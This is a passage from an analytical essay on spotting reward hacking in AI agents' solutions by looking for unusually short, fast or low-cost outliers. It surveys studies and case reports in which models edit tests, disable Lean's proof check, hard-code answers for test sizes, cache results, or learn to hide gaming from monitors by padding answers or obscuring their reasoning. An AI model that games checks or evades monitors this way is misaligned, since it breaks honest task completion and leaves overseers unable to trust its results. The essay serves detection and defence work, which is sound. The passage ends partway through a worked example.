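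Models often justify a shortcut by the effort it saves. Of the gamed runs with visible reasoning, 72% included an explicit justification. One model wrote that looking in a metadata folder would be "much more efficient than scanning hundreds of megabytes of raw logs".

These are individual cases, however, and no published study appears to compare tool-call counts in gamed and honest runs of the same tasks. Thaman's median counts cover only successful honest runs.

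The public dataset from *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) is probably the best material for such a comparison. It contains 3,632 gamed and 2,352 honest runs by three models on 331 command-line tasks, but the paper gives no step or token counts for either group. Anyone who counted them would also have to allow for a difference in the prompts, because the models were instructed to look for ways around the verifier in the gamed runs but not in the honest ones.

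Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, used this dataset to train small detectors. A detector that read the agents' reasoning as well as their actions ranked a random gamed run above a random run without gaming 95% of the time. One trained only on the task description, tool calls and their outputs did so 76% of the time. At a threshold that flagged 5% of runs without gaming, the first detector caught 83% of gamed runs and the second 23%.

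The second detector relied mostly on what the commands did. It tended to catch agents that searched for the verifier's files, and it missed those whose commands looked like ordinary folder browsing. If gamed runs were consistently much shorter, it might also have learned to use length, but it reads at most 4,096 tokens and averages over them, which makes length hard to detect.

In long runs, gaming can be a tiny fraction of the commands. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) assembled 169 gamed transcripts of agents doing machine-learning research. The median transcript has 264 commands, and the median number of gaming commands is one. Adding one command to 264 changes the total by less than half a percent. One transcript, however, has 383 gaming commands. The researchers inserted the gaming into 128 of the transcripts, so the dataset doesn't show how much work an agent skips when it games naturally.

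A high count can also be misleading. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) describes research agents whose training rewarded correctly formatted tool calls along with correct answers. Some learned to make calls and ignore the results. The agents' reasoning and answers stayed the same even when the tools' results were changed in a way that should have mattered. Like the long justifications in the mathematics experiments, these calls made it look as though the agent had done the work.

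### The same model in different software

An agent's token count also depends heavily on its scaffold, the software that passes the model's commands to the computer and returns the results. In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran 1,300 attempts at 20 very long programming tasks. GPT-5.5 used a median of 0.4 million tokens per attempt in a scaffold called Terminus 2 and 4.8 million in OpenAI's Codex. Claude Opus 4.7 used 4.4 million in Terminus 2 and 21.9 million in Claude Code.

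The models wrote only about 0.5% of all the tokens. Most of the rest was earlier material that the scaffold resent with each new request. An agent's total token count therefore mainly measures how many requests it made and how much history each one included, so a threshold set for one scaffold would not work for another.

The GPT-5.5 results are weak evidence that gaming saves tokens. In a subset of the model's failed attempts, Desai and colleagues classed 57% of those in Terminus 2 as gaming, compared with 24% of those in Codex, which used twelve times as many tokens. But the two scaffolds differ in many other ways, and the Terminus 2 figure is based on 42 failures.

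Honest solutions can also use few tokens. On a task to rewrite and speed up a robotics program, passing attempts used a median of 2.2 million tokens and failing ones used 9.0 million. On a task about comparing biological networks, the medians were almost equal, at 18.5 and 19.5 million. The audit found 132 submissions that tried to bypass the verifier, and none of them earned a reward, so the low-token passes on the robotics task were honest as far as the audit could detect. Flagging low token use would have caught some of the best work.

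## How often is an outlier honest?

No one has measured how often outliers are honest across tasks in general. A few groups have checked the fastest solutions to particular tasks and found that anywhere from none to all of them were honest.

The most instructive case is a programming test that Anthropic used to hire performance engineers. Candidates sped up a program for a simulated processor and were scored on the number of clock cycles it took. Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best human result within the two-hour limit, so the company retired the test and published it in January 2026 as an open challenge. The starting program takes 147,734 cycles, and Claude's best result at the time was 1,363.

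Anthropic (2026) soon added a warning to the published code. None of the solutions scoring below 1,300 that it received on the first day were valid. In each case, a language model had changed the tests to make the problem easier. For example, the simulator can run several processor cores, but the challenge deliberately sets the number to one. A model might write code for several cores and, when the code runs no faster, change the setting as if it were a bug.

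A cut-off at 1,300 cycles would have been right every time that day, although Anthropic doesn't say how many solutions fell below it. But the company already had a valid human result, which it keeps secret, that was "substantially better" than 1,363 cycles. On 9 February, *I tried Anthropic's Performance Takehome* (2026) described a human solution that takes 1,218 cycles. Paradigm's *About the Anthropic Take-Home Challenge*, the guide to a public leaderboard, now lists a run by Claude Fable 5 at 999 cycles.

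| Cycles | Result |
|---|---|
| 1,990 | GLM 5.2, a Chinese model, in three hours |
| 1,790 | Claude Opus 4.5 in a casual session, about equal to the best human in two hours |
| 1,404 | GLM 5.2 in 48 hours |
| 1,378 | Claude Opus 4.8 in three hours |
| 1,363 | Claude Opus 4.5 after many hours |
| Below 1,300 | Invalid in every case on the first day |
| 1,218 | A human in February 2026 |
| 999 | Claude Fable 5 in four hours |

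A threshold based on past results goes out of date as solvers improve. The right threshold also depends on the solver. A score of 1,300 after three hours would still deserve a close look if it came from GLM 5.2, but it would be a poor result for Fable 5.

Gamed solutions may tend to appear before honest ones, because changing a test file takes a model a few minutes, while the human who reached 1,218 had to write a small compiler. If so, the earliest outliers on a new task deserve more suspicion than later ones with the same score.

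The 999 run is less certain than the human result. Paradigm scores competitors on nine fresh sets of random data and runs their instructions on its trusted simulator, so changing the tests wouldn't help a competitor. But Paradigm lists the model runs separately as reference points, doesn't say whether they went through the same process, and warns that they may not be reproducible. *Anthropics Compiler Challenge*, written about two weeks after the release, supports the result by explaining how a valid solution can take fewer than 1,000 cycles.

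### Two limits that were too high

The test also shows that a reviewer could easily calculate the wrong floor. The program sends 256 input values down a binary tree. In each of 16 rounds, it fetches the number at each value's current node, combines the two, scrambles the result, and goes left if the result is even or right if it is odd. That seems to require 256 × 16, or 4,096, fetches. The processor can make two per cycle, so the floor appears to be 2,048 cycles.

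Every input starts at the top of the tree, so one fetch there can serve all 256. The next three levels contain only two, four and eight numbers, so the program can load those once and use other instructions to pick the right one for each input. The inputs return to the top after 11 rounds, so each of these four levels comes up twice, and together they make up half of the rounds. The other half do need many different numbers. Loading the four levels only once removes half of the 4,096 fetches and lowers the memory limit to about 1,024 cycles.

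*Anthropics Compiler Challenge* goes further. It groups the fetches into 512 batches of eight and says that a program can profitably replace more than 280 of these batches. Replacing 280 leaves 232, which need only 928 cycles.

In *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, Tristan Hume, who designed the test, describes watching Claude Opus 4.5 run into a similar problem. Claude stopped work because it thought it had reached a memory limit it could not overcome, which is also what most humans conclude. When Hume told Claude what cycle count was possible, it found a way around the limit.

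*I tried Anthropic's Performance Takehome* also calculates a limit for arithmetic. It counts 16 operations per input per round, or 65,536 in total, and the processor can do about 60 per cycle, which gives 1,092 cycles. According to the post, this limit holds only if the program computes everything exactly as described. The 999-cycle run is about 9% below it, so if that run is valid, it must have avoided some of those operations. Like the floor for ordinary matrix multiplication, the limit may apply only to one method of doing the task.

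### Solutions that the setter did not expect

Some outliers come from better ideas than the setter had. Hume reports that the strongest entries from human candidates included clever optimisations he hadn't anticipated. He later wrote a problem for a replacement test about rearranging data efficiently in a processor's registers, the small stores it calculates from. Claude Opus 4.5 surprised him by reorganising the whole computation so that the data no longer needed rearranging.

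Hume thought this was a great optimisation, but changed the problem to rule it out because it wouldn't have worked in the real program that inspired the test. The solution was honest, although it avoided the skill he wanted to measure. If he had written the new rule first, the same program would have broken it.

A solution can also be far ahead of the others because it uses better tools. NVIDIA entered its own library routines in the contests of GPU MODE, a community of GPU programmers, and says its sorting entry was two to four times faster than the next best. The claim is self-reported but plausible, since specialists have tuned the library over many years. Like the one-line answer `sorted(xs)` to the earlier sorting exercise, the entry relies on existing library code, so a contest that required hand-written code would reject both.

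AI agents can also beat the problem setters' intended solution. Sakana AI reports that its agent won a four-hour programming contest against 804 humans with an algorithm that outperformed the intended one. The contest rewarded a high score rather than a low cost, but a reviewer who treated the intended solution as the best possible would have flagged the winner.

### Tasks with trivial answers

On a badly designed task, an honest solution can be implausibly fast. For *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering*, METR reviewed 250 KernelBench tasks and removed 45 (18%). Its checks on the tasks' outputs were much like those of Lange and colleagues. For example, it removed tasks whose outputs hardly changed between random inputs. It kept some other tasks but changed them so that their outputs varied more.

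Some of the problem tasks had answers that simplify to a constant. METR's example is mean(softmax(x)). The n outputs of a softmax add up to 1, so their mean is always 1/n. A program can return 1/n without reading x.

Another example is relu(x − 2). If every test input is below 2, the correct output is always zero, so a program that only returns zeros passes. But it would be wrong for an input of 3, where the answer is 1.

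Averaging a large amount of data can have a similar effect. The mean of n independent numbers with standard deviation σ has a standard deviation of σ/√n. For a million numbers with a standard deviation of 1, that is 0.001, a tenth of the error KernelBench allowed, so a program that always returned the expected mean would almost never fail. METR repaired some of these tasks by randomly changing how widely the inputs vary.

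Whether exploiting such a task is gaming depends on what the solver was asked to do. METR asked for a faster program with the same input-output behaviour. Returning 1/n for mean(softmax(x)) meets that request for every possible input, so it is honest, even though the task is worthless. Returning zeros for relu(x − 2) doesn't meet it, because the output is right for the test inputs but not for all inputs. Returning the expected mean doesn't meet it either, because the program passes only because its error is within the verifier's tolerance.

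By this standard, the GPT-5.5 kernel that returned its input instead of computing ReLU was gaming. It did this only for arrays of the test's size and used a real ReLU kernel for all others, which *KernelBench-Verified* takes as a sign that the gaming was deliberate. The size check alone is weak evidence, because engineers often write special code for particular sizes. The stronger evidence is that the kernel gives the wrong answer for any array of the test's size that contains a negative number.

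Clear instructions make these cases easier to judge. The *GSO* prompt, for example, requires agents to make general improvements and not to "overoptimize for just the specific inputs" in the test script, so an agent that relies on a quirk of those inputs is breaking a stated rule.

The number of flawed tasks depends on what counts as a flaw. Lange and colleagues rejected close to 90 of 200 KernelBench tasks, a much larger share than METR did, mainly because they also rejected tasks with wasteful reference programs. METR's agents still reached a 6.5-fold speedup on 5.4% of the remaining tasks, and their best speedup was 30-fold. METR had inspected solutions by hand, so speedups that large are not by themselves good evidence of gaming on this benchmark.

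### Bugs and measurement errors

An absurdly fast result can also come from a bug. Wafer's *Case Study* (2026) describes a kernel written by the company's AI agent that seemed to run about 105 times as fast as PyTorch. The kernel needed 256 bytes more than AMD's MI300X chip allows in the fast memory shared by a group of threads. It stored 16,384 numbers there, which filled the entire 65,536 bytes, and also needed two arrays of 128 bytes each.

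The software on that machine didn't report an error. The kernel ran, returned garbage after 0.020 ms, and still passed the correctness check, which allowed errors of up to 0.001. A nearly uniform softmax over 16,384 numbers gives values of about 0.00006, so an array of zeros would probably have passed too.

Wafer investigated because the speedup looked wrong, and calculating the minimum runtime would have confirmed the suspicion. The matrix occupies about 1.07 billion bytes, and the MI300X can read about 5.3 trillion bytes per second, so reading the matrix takes at least 0.2 ms, ten times the kernel's reported runtime.

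The code contains every step of the task, and the excess memory is exactly the size of the two small arrays, so this looks like an honest attempt with a mistake in it, although Wafer presents it as reward hacking. The kernel still passed without doing the task, so it counts as gaming in the broad sense, like the lucky wrong programs in Zhang's experiment. The flag is correct for checking whether the result is valid, but a false alarm for measuring how often the model tries to cheat.

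METR had to make similar decisions. It removed one result that was "way too fast", apparently because the kernel received memory that still held the reference answer. It also discarded 17 solutions that used several GPU streams, because its timer couldn't measure them reliably. Hiding work on another stream is a known exploit, but streams also have legitimate uses. METR didn't say which of the 17 were honest, so any estimate of the honest share has to either exclude such cases or guess.

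Errors in the test software can distort a time without any fault in the solution. Arellano, in *Where Did My Microseconds Go?*, describes a test that timed a reference kernel, spent about 30 seconds compiling the new one, and then timed that. During the wait, the operating system moved the program to another processor core, whose cache did not yet hold the data needed to launch kernels quickly. With no warm-up runs, the new kernel took 23.64 µs, compared with 16.39 µs for the reference, so it looked 44% slower. After ten warm-up runs it took 18.45 µs, or 13% longer than the reference. (Arellano says it was 12% faster by then, but the published times don't support that.)

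This error made the new kernel look slow, so it wouldn't have produced an abnormally fast result. If the test had slowed the reference instead, a legitimate kernel would have looked faster than it was. The largest effect in the post roughly doubled the measured time, so an error like this might explain an apparent speedup of 2x but not one of 100x.

Detectors can also flag honest work for reasons unrelated to speed. METR ran a public challenge in which people wrote fast prefix-sum kernels and Claude checked them for gaming. *When the AI Safety Net Catches the Wrong Fish* describes one participant's rejected kernel, to which the participant had added a standard setting meant to hide memory delays. Claude wrote in its review that the kernel was legitimate, but the system still marked it as gaming.

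The kernel processed 423,264 elements per second, slightly fewer than the about 430,000 that the participant's earlier version processed, so a search for unusually fast solutions would not have flagged it. The contradiction between the review and the verdict suggests a fault in the system rather than a difficult judgement, but the participant's account doesn't establish the cause.

### How many fast solutions are gamed?

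The best-known figures come from GSO, a benchmark in which agents speed up real software libraries. Shetty and Jain gave GPT-5 each agent's patch, the expert's patch and the tests, asked it several times whether the agent had gamed the task, and took the majority verdict. On average, this method flagged 30% of attempts as gamed. Flagged attempts that passed the correctness tests made up 18% of all attempts, and those that also reached at least 95% of the expert's speedup made up 1% to 5%.

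All these percentages are shares of all attempts, including those that failed. A reviewer judging a fast solution needs the share of fast solutions that are gamed, which can be much higher. In the results published for *GSO*, 12.5% of o3's attempts and 5.0% of Kimi-K2's met the strict speed requirement. If between 1% and 5% of all attempts were both fast and gamed, the gamed share of fast solutions would be 8% to 40% for o3 and 20% to 100% for Kimi-K2. These ranges are wide because Shetty and Jain's text doesn't give a separate gaming rate for each model.

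Shetty and Jain take the fall from 18% to between 1% and 5% as a sign that most exploits are too crude to produce large speedups. But most honest patches also fall short of the expert's speed, so gaming may be about as common among fast patches as among correct ones. For example, if 75% of attempts passed the correctness tests and 10% were also fast enough, exploits would make up 24% of the correct attempts (18 out of 75) and, using 3% as the lower figure, 30% of the fast ones (3 out of 10).

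Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PerfAgent*, give figures that allow a direct calculation. They tested several agents on GSO's 102 tasks and on 100 tasks from a similar benchmark, SWE-fficiency-Lite. They counted the patches that reached at least 95% of the expert's speedup, before and after removing those that a detector had marked as gamed. OpenHands and Codex are existing agents, while PerfAgent is their own system, which repeatedly tells the model which parts of the program are slow. Converting their percentages to numbers of tasks gives:

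| Benchmark | Model and agent | Fast patches | Judged gamed | Share gamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | GPT-5.1, OpenHands | 21 | 1 | 5% |
| GSO | GPT-5.1, PerfAgent | 45 | 5 | 11% |
| GSO | Kimi-K2, OpenHands | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| GSO | Kimi-K2, PerfAgent | 11 | 5 | 45% |
| SWE-fficiency-Lite | GPT-5.1, Codex | 39 | 0 | 0% |
| SWE-fficiency-Lite | GPT-5.1, PerfAgent | 75 | 1 | 1% |
| SWE-fficiency-Lite | Kimi-K2, OpenHands | 26 | 4 | 15% |
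| SWE-fficiency-Lite | Kimi-K2, PerfAgent | 46 | 14 | 30% |

The detector classified roughly 90% or more of GPT-5.1's fast patches as honest, and between 40% and 85% of Kimi-K2's. Some of these counts are very small, and each agent attempted each task only once. The threshold for a fast patch is also too low to isolate outliers, since matching the expert is the benchmark's goal. The gamed share might be higher among patches that were, for example, ten times as fast as the expert's, but the published figures don't separate those.

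The way the test measured time had a large effect on the share of fast patches that were gamed. In one experiment on SWE-fficiency-Lite, Deng and colleagues let GPT-5.1 make repeated attempts and told it only its measured speed after each one. The test ran the same work many times and reported an average, so a program could do the work once, store the result, and return it on every later run. The detector marked 18 of 62 fast patches as gamed, or 29%. When Deng and colleagues repeated the experiment and timed only the first run, it marked 3 of 49, or 6%. The number of honest fast patches barely changed, from 44 to 46. Meeting the same speed threshold was therefore much stronger evidence of gaming when the test averaged many runs than when it timed only the first.

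The gamed share also depends on how a reviewer classifies stored results. Fourteen of the 18 gamed patches kept results or other data for later runs, which many real programs do to save time. If a reviewer accepted all 14 as honest, the gamed share would fall from 29% to 6%. That would be too generous, since the model was told not to optimise only for the inputs in the test script. But storing results can be a real improvement if users often repeat the same operation and the program discards old results when the data changes.

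Another of the 18 is harder to classify. The task was to speed up a matrix-rotating function in the plotting library Matplotlib. The patch only recorded the new angle and delayed calculating the matrix until something needed it, which never happened in the timed program. Delaying work like this is a common optimisation, and the patch may give the right result whenever a user asks for one. Deng and colleagues reviewed every flagged patch by hand but acknowledge that their detector may flag legitimate shortcuts.

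### From base rate to precision

Without a direct count, Bayes' rule gives the precision of a flag, which is the share of flagged solutions that are gamed. If b is the base rate of gaming, s is the share of gamed solutions that are outliers, and f is the share of honest solutions that are outliers, then

precision = b × s / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

Suppose that s is 60% and f is 1%. Both numbers are assumptions, since no one has measured them for short, fast or cheap outliers in general. The base rate could be 0.7%, which METR found for o3 on general software tasks, or 14.5%, the share of submissions that *SOL-ExecBench* rejected.

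At a base rate of 0.7%, 100,000 solutions include 700 gamed ones, of which 420 are outliers, and 99,300 honest ones, of which 993 are outliers. Flagging every outlier therefore has a precision of about 30% (420 of 1,413), and the other 70% of flagged solutions are honest. At a base rate of 14.5%, the flagged solutions include 8,700 gamed ones and 855 honest ones, so the precision is about 91%.

The result is very sensitive to the share of honest solutions that are outliers:

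| Honest solutions that are outliers (assumed) | Precision at a base rate of 0.7% | Precision at a base rate of 14.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 81% | 99% |
| 1% | 30% | 91% |
| 5% | 8% | 67% |
| 50% | 1% | 17% |

A threshold moves down this table as it goes out of date, because more honest solutions fall below it. On the first day of its challenge, Anthropic received no honest solution below 1,300 cycles. If half of all honest solutions are now below 1,300, a score in that range is almost no evidence of gaming, and the precision is close to the base rate.

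A high base rate can also make a poor detector look good. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) describes an example that doesn't involve unusually short, fast or cheap solutions. An automatic optimiser rewrote a model's prompts to raise its reward, and a monitor flagged prompts that described a way to game the test. On a version of the multiple-choice exam MMLU with hints, 95% of the flagged prompts led the model to game the test at least a fifth of the time. But the monitor flagged 30 of the 56 prompts that rarely or never did so, a false-positive rate of 54%.

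The precision was high because only 56 of the 632 prompts were harmless by this measure. Flagging every prompt would have given a precision of about 91%, so the monitor added very little. In the Word Chain setting, the monitor had almost the same precision, 94%, but a false-positive rate of only 5%. About 61% of the prompts there led to gaming, so the flag was much more informative.

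## What does a search for cheap outliers miss?

A search for outliers can miss gaming that looks ordinary. A small comparison by METR gives some idea of how often this happens. METR looked for gaming in runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) on RE-Bench in two ways. It inspected runs with anomalously high scores, which on tasks that reward speed are also the fastest, and it used a prompted language model as a monitor to read the transcripts and report suspected cheating.

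The score search found three of the five known gamed runs. The monitor found four, including the two that the score search missed.

Ecologists use this kind of overlap to estimate the size of animal populations. If the two methods worked independently, the estimated total would be 3 × 4 / 2, or 6 gamed runs, one more than they found between them. But an overlap of two runs is far too small for a reliable estimate, and the methods are probably not independent, since both could miss a subtle exploit with an ordinary score. The true number could well be higher, and METR warns that it may have missed a lot of gaming.

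Monitors rely on what the agent writes about its own actions, a weakness that score searches don't share. Bercovich and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rate transcripts for suspicion, using a threshold that flagged 5% of honest runs. It caught 82% of gamed runs when it saw the full transcript, 62% when the reasoning was rewritten to leave out mentions of gaming, and 44% when only the commands and their outputs remained. An abnormal runtime is just as visible without the commentary, so it makes sense to use both methods.

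### Why both methods raise false alarms

METR says both methods have a very high false-positive rate but gives no figure. It used them only to choose runs for people to review.

An anomalously high score may come from the best honest run. Even after reading a run, METR sometimes couldn't tell whether the model had gamed the task. One RE-Bench task allows only a small set of PyTorch operations, but models often used forbidden ones and got very high scores because the scorer didn't always detect them. The models may have been gaming the task or may have forgotten the rule, so METR left the task out of its results.

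Transcripts can be ambiguous too. On a task about programming contest problems, agents often assumed the answers were available and wrote code to read them, but there were none. METR counted this as gaming because the habit may have come from gaming in training, but acknowledged that it might not be cheating.

### Failed attempts and capped scores

A search for cheap outliers misses failed attempts at gaming, because it only looks at passing solutions. In METR's tests of o3, high scores revealed gaming in three groups of tasks. METR then read every o3 run in those groups and found far more examples, because many of the attempts had failed.

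Sometimes every attempt to game the verifier fails. Of the 1,300 runs that Desai and colleagues audited, 13.8% included at least one step towards an exploit and 10.2% submitted a bypass, but no bypass earned a reward. A search of only the passing solutions would therefore have missed the difference between GPT-5.5, which submitted a bypass in 26% of its 200 runs, and Claude Opus 4.7, which did so in 0.5%.

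How much this matters depends on the purpose of the search. In training, a failed attempt to game the verifier earns no reward, so the algorithm doesn't reinforce it. But someone who wants to know how a model would behave with a weaker verifier needs to count those attempts too.

Searching for unusual scores also doesn't work when scores have a ceiling. METR's HCAST tasks cap scores at 1, and many award only 0 or 1, so a successful gamed run can get the same score as an honest one. METR relied on the monitor for these tasks. A reviewer could still compare tool calls or runtimes, though those measures have their own problems.

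### Modest gains

METR doesn't explain why the score search missed two runs, but such a search would miss gaming that raises a score only slightly or not at all. A kernel that skips one small step or secretly calculates with fewer digits can be a little faster than other kernels without being an outlier.

Training can reinforce a small gain as strongly as a large one. The usual version of GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm, rates each attempt by how many standard deviations its reward lies above the average for the same problem. Suppose the reward is the speedup, and seven honest kernels all score 1.0 while a gamed one scores 1.1. The gamed kernel lies √7, or about 2.6, standard deviations above the average, just as it would if it scored 10. In practice, honest times vary, so a 10% gain would stand out somewhat less, but training can still reinforce gaming that doesn't produce an absurd number.

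### When most solutions are gamed

Comparing a solution with others for the same task works only while most of them are legitimate. Suppose a task has eight passing solutions, a legitimate one takes 40 tool calls, a gamed one takes 5, and a rule flags any solution that takes fewer than half the median number of calls.

| Gamed solutions | Median calls | Threshold | Gamed solutions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
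| 1 | 40 | 20 | 1 |
| 3 | 40 | 20 | 3 |
| 4 | 22.5 | 11.25 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 7 | 5 | 2.5 | 0 |

The rule flags every gamed solution when there are four, but none when there are five. In a training run, the number of flags would rise and then drop to zero just as most solutions became gamed, and a developer might conclude that gaming had stopped. If the rule also flagged solutions above twice the median, it would flag the three honest solutions in the case with five gamed ones.

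A threshold of 20 calls, set before training, would still flag every gamed solution. Plotting the median number of calls would also help, since a sudden fall from 40 to 5 is suspicious in itself.

Gaming can become much more common than this. Moya and colleagues trained a small language model to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. Their verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint in which those two were right and the earlier ones wrong. After 20 rounds of training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test problems, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers had made gaming easy to learn by first training the model on examples that included gamed answers, but o3 gamed METR's fine-tuning task in every run without such preparation.

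A model can also start gaming partway through a run. Roth and colleagues had models play ten games of Wordle, a word-guessing game, with a memory of earlier games and a hidden solution that they could find. Three of the models cheated. They often needed several games to discover the exploit, but after first using it, they almost always used it again. The later games in such a run would look normal beside one another, and only a comparison with the earlier ones might show the change.

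### Gaming that costs more than honest work

The Wordle result also suggests that finding an exploit can take a lot of effort even if repeating it takes little. In Zheng and colleagues' longer runs, the median first attempt at gaming came 60% of the way through, and the median first success at 76%. They don't compare these runs with honest runs on the same tasks, so the timing doesn't show that gaming takes more effort than solving the task honestly.

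In one of their examples, an agent had to prove a theorem in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. It first tried to tamper with stored build files and gave up. Then it edited the source code to turn off Lean's final proof check and submitted an invalid proof, which the verifier accepted. The failed exploit added to the total work in the run.

Gaming can also make the code itself longer. In the dataset from Bercovich and colleagues, 312 of the 3,632 gamed runs added code that did nothing except satisfy a check of the program's text. But 2,243 runs produced programs that passed the tests with no real logic, and many of those are probably short. Code length might therefore still help detect the most common kind of gaming in this dataset, though the models were told to look for exploits and might choose different ones without that instruction.

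### Penalising cheap solutions in training

If solutions that use unusually little compute are often gamed, a developer might want to reward them less. No published experiment appears to have tested this as a defence against gaming, but researchers have rewarded long reasoning for other reasons, which in effect penalises short reasoning.

A search for abnormally short solutions can miss models that game a reward by writing more. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), a model trained with a length-based reward eventually lengthened its reasoning on hard questions by repeating itself instead of learning to solve them. The pressure to write more was strongest when the model's accuracy was low. A separate penalty for repeated phrases improved performance and shortened the reasoning. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) also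 found that models exploited rewards for length. The study also tested a reward for particular reasoning steps, but counted no more than 20 per solution so that the model wouldn't just learn to write the keywords.

Padding wouldn't defeat a penalty on the TRACE score, which measures how early in its reasoning a model could have earned the reward. But Wang and colleagues expect, though they haven't tested it, that a model would learn to keep the score low by using the loophole only once its reasoning is complete. With cuts at every quarter of the reasoning, a response that earned nothing until the end would score 0.125, lower than the honest response in the earlier example.

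Baker and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI used a language model to look for signs of gaming in another model's chain of thought. This detected more gaming than looking only at outcomes. But when they made the monitor's verdict part of the reward, the model learned under strong training pressure to game without revealing its intent in the chain of thought. They penalized suspicious reasoning rather than unusually short or fast solutions, so the result applies to cheap outliers only by analogy. The analogy seems fair because in both cases a model can change the sign being monitored and still game.

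The most detailed newer experiments are in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on programming problems it could pass by replacing the function that ran the tests. Each setup had ten runs. The model learned to game the tests in all ten without a monitor, and in most even when an LLM judge penalised suspected gaming.

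The model wrote no chain of thought, so the judge read only the finished answers. Under the penalty, the gamed answers became more elaborate. The share with a block of explanation after the code rose from 5% to 29%, and the share that printed labelled test cases rose from 5% to 21%. Each feature correlated only very weakly with the judge's mistakes, so neither alone explains how the model escaped detection. But additions like these would make a search for short answers less useful.

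Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors that made random mistakes. Some that were right only 70% of the time worked at least as well as real monitors that had been equally or more accurate before training. A real monitor's mistakes follow a pattern that the model can learn, whereas random mistakes don't. A threshold on length, time or cost would have an especially simple pattern of mistakes, because it would miss every gamed solution above it.

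Their reward values let us calculate how accurately a penalty must be applied. An answer earned 0.5 for running and 3 more for passing the tests, and the penalty was 3. If the monitor catches 90% of gamed answers, gaming earns an average of 0.5 + 3 − 0.9 × 3, or 0.8. An honest model that solves 35% of the problems and is penalized by mistake 10% of the time earns 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3, or 1.25. Honest work earns more, but only if the monitor catches more than 75% of gamed answers. If padding hides half of the gamed answers from the monitor, gaming earns an average of 2.0.

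Penalising one sign of gaming can also make others less reliable. When training against one judge cut that judge's accuracy by 43%, the accuracy of three judges not used in the training fell by 30% to 34%. Penalising cheap solutions might likewise weaken other ways of checking them.

### Dropping the sample or repairing the verifier

A developer can instead drop flagged solutions from training, so they earn neither a reward nor a penalty. Training then favors disguised gaming less than it would with a penalty, but still favors it. If half the gamed solutions are short and half are padded, and the short ones are dropped, the padded ones still earn the reward.

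Wong and colleagues got mixed results. Alongside the judge, they tested a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. When they penalised answers the probe flagged, the model learned to change its activations to avoid detection. Dropping those answers instead prevented this, but some runs still learned kinds of gaming that the probe had never been able to detect. With the judge, dropping answers worked no better than penalising them.

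Heavier penalties suppressed gaming better but also caused new failures. In the harshest setup, 40% of runs ended with the model giving only wrong answers.

METR recommends using a monitor to find exploits and then fixing the scoring code, rather than punishing the model. This is harder because someone has to understand each exploit, but a repaired verifier rejects the padded version of an exploit as well as the short one. METR also warns that if obvious gaming disappears after a model is penalised for it, developers should look more carefully for hidden gaming before assuming the problem is solved.

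Some repairs can block many exploits at once. Zheng and colleagues worked out which of their documented exploits would have been impossible under each of six security measures. For four of the seven classes of weakness they identified, running the verifier in a separate environment would have removed the problem in 82% to 95% of the affected tasks. But none of the six measures helped when the verifier's standard for success was too weak, as with a sorting test that accepts an empty list.

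When the standard is hard to repair, the developer can check some of the accepted answers. Moya and colleagues did this in the digit-replacement task, and adjusted training to make the errors they found less likely without slowing the rise in the acceptance rate. Any drop in gamed answers is therefore matched by an equal rise in correct ones. Accuracy on test problems was 97.2% when they checked every accepted answer and 95.2% when they checked a quarter. This adjustment is also a kind of penalty, but it depends on whether the answer is right, so padding a wrong answer doesn't help the model avoid it.

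### The cost to honest short solutions

A penalty on unusually short, fast or low-compute solutions would also punish some of a model's best work. At 30% precision, as in the earlier low-base-rate example, it would fall on seven honest solutions for every three gamed ones. In the sorting exercise, it would teach the model to write a long routine instead of `return sorted(xs)`.

Runs that use fewer tokens can even succeed more often, as on the robotics task mentioned earlier. Across all tasks the difference was small. When Desai and colleagues ranked each task's runs by token use, the lowest fifth passed 11.3% of the time and the highest fifth 8.3%.

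Wong and colleagues recommend sensitive monitors that accept more false alarms. In a test with medical questions, a probe with a lower threshold and other improvements reduced gaming to the level of a model trained without the loophole, and lowered performance by only 1.2%. False alarms from a penalty on unusually short solutions might do more harm, because they would always fall on the shortest honest solutions and so push the model towards longer ones. Dropping those solutions instead of penalizing them would prevent this, but the model would lose some of its best examples. Repairing the verifier avoids both problems, because a correct short solution still passes.

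## How should a flagged solution be checked?

A developer has to find out which flagged solutions are gamed before dropping those solutions from training or repairing the verifier that accepted them. An expert can usually tell by reading a solution carefully, but this is slow. A practical review therefore starts with quick automatic rules and tests, and leaves only the unresolved cases for an expert to read.

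*FrogNano* (Kim, Shi and colleagues, 2026) checked a small coding model's runs in two stages. Simple rules searched 2,499 runs for suspicious commands and edits and flagged 546. An LLM judge then confirmed gaming in 31 of those, or 5.7%. The rules were deliberately loose, because the judge could clear an honest run that they flagged but would never see a gamed run that they missed.

### Choosing what to flag

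Any solution with a runtime below the task's floor should go to review first, because that comparison doesn't depend on other solutions. The rest should be compared with other solutions to the same task, preferably on a logarithmic scale, where half the median time is as far from the median as twice the median time.

Results from *Multi-step SWE* suggest that a logarithmic scale fits performance data. Across its 18 optimisation tasks, the correct results had a median speedup of 3.71x, with quartiles of 2.08x and 7.21x. The upper quartile is 3.50 above the median, while the lower is only 1.63 below it. The quartiles are nearly symmetrical as ratios, since the upper quartile is 1.94 times the median and the median is 1.78 times the lower quartile.

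Suppose ten programs pass the tests for one task, with these runtimes in milliseconds:

2, 11, 14, 16, 19, 21, 25, 30, 38, 90

A common rule flags anything more than two standard deviations below the mean. Here the mean is 26.6 ms and the standard deviation is 24.4 ms, so the threshold is about −22 ms, and the rule could never flag a fast program. The slow program at 90 ms causes much of the problem, but even without it the threshold would be about −2 ms.

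The logarithmic version works as follows:

1. Find the median, which is 20 ms.
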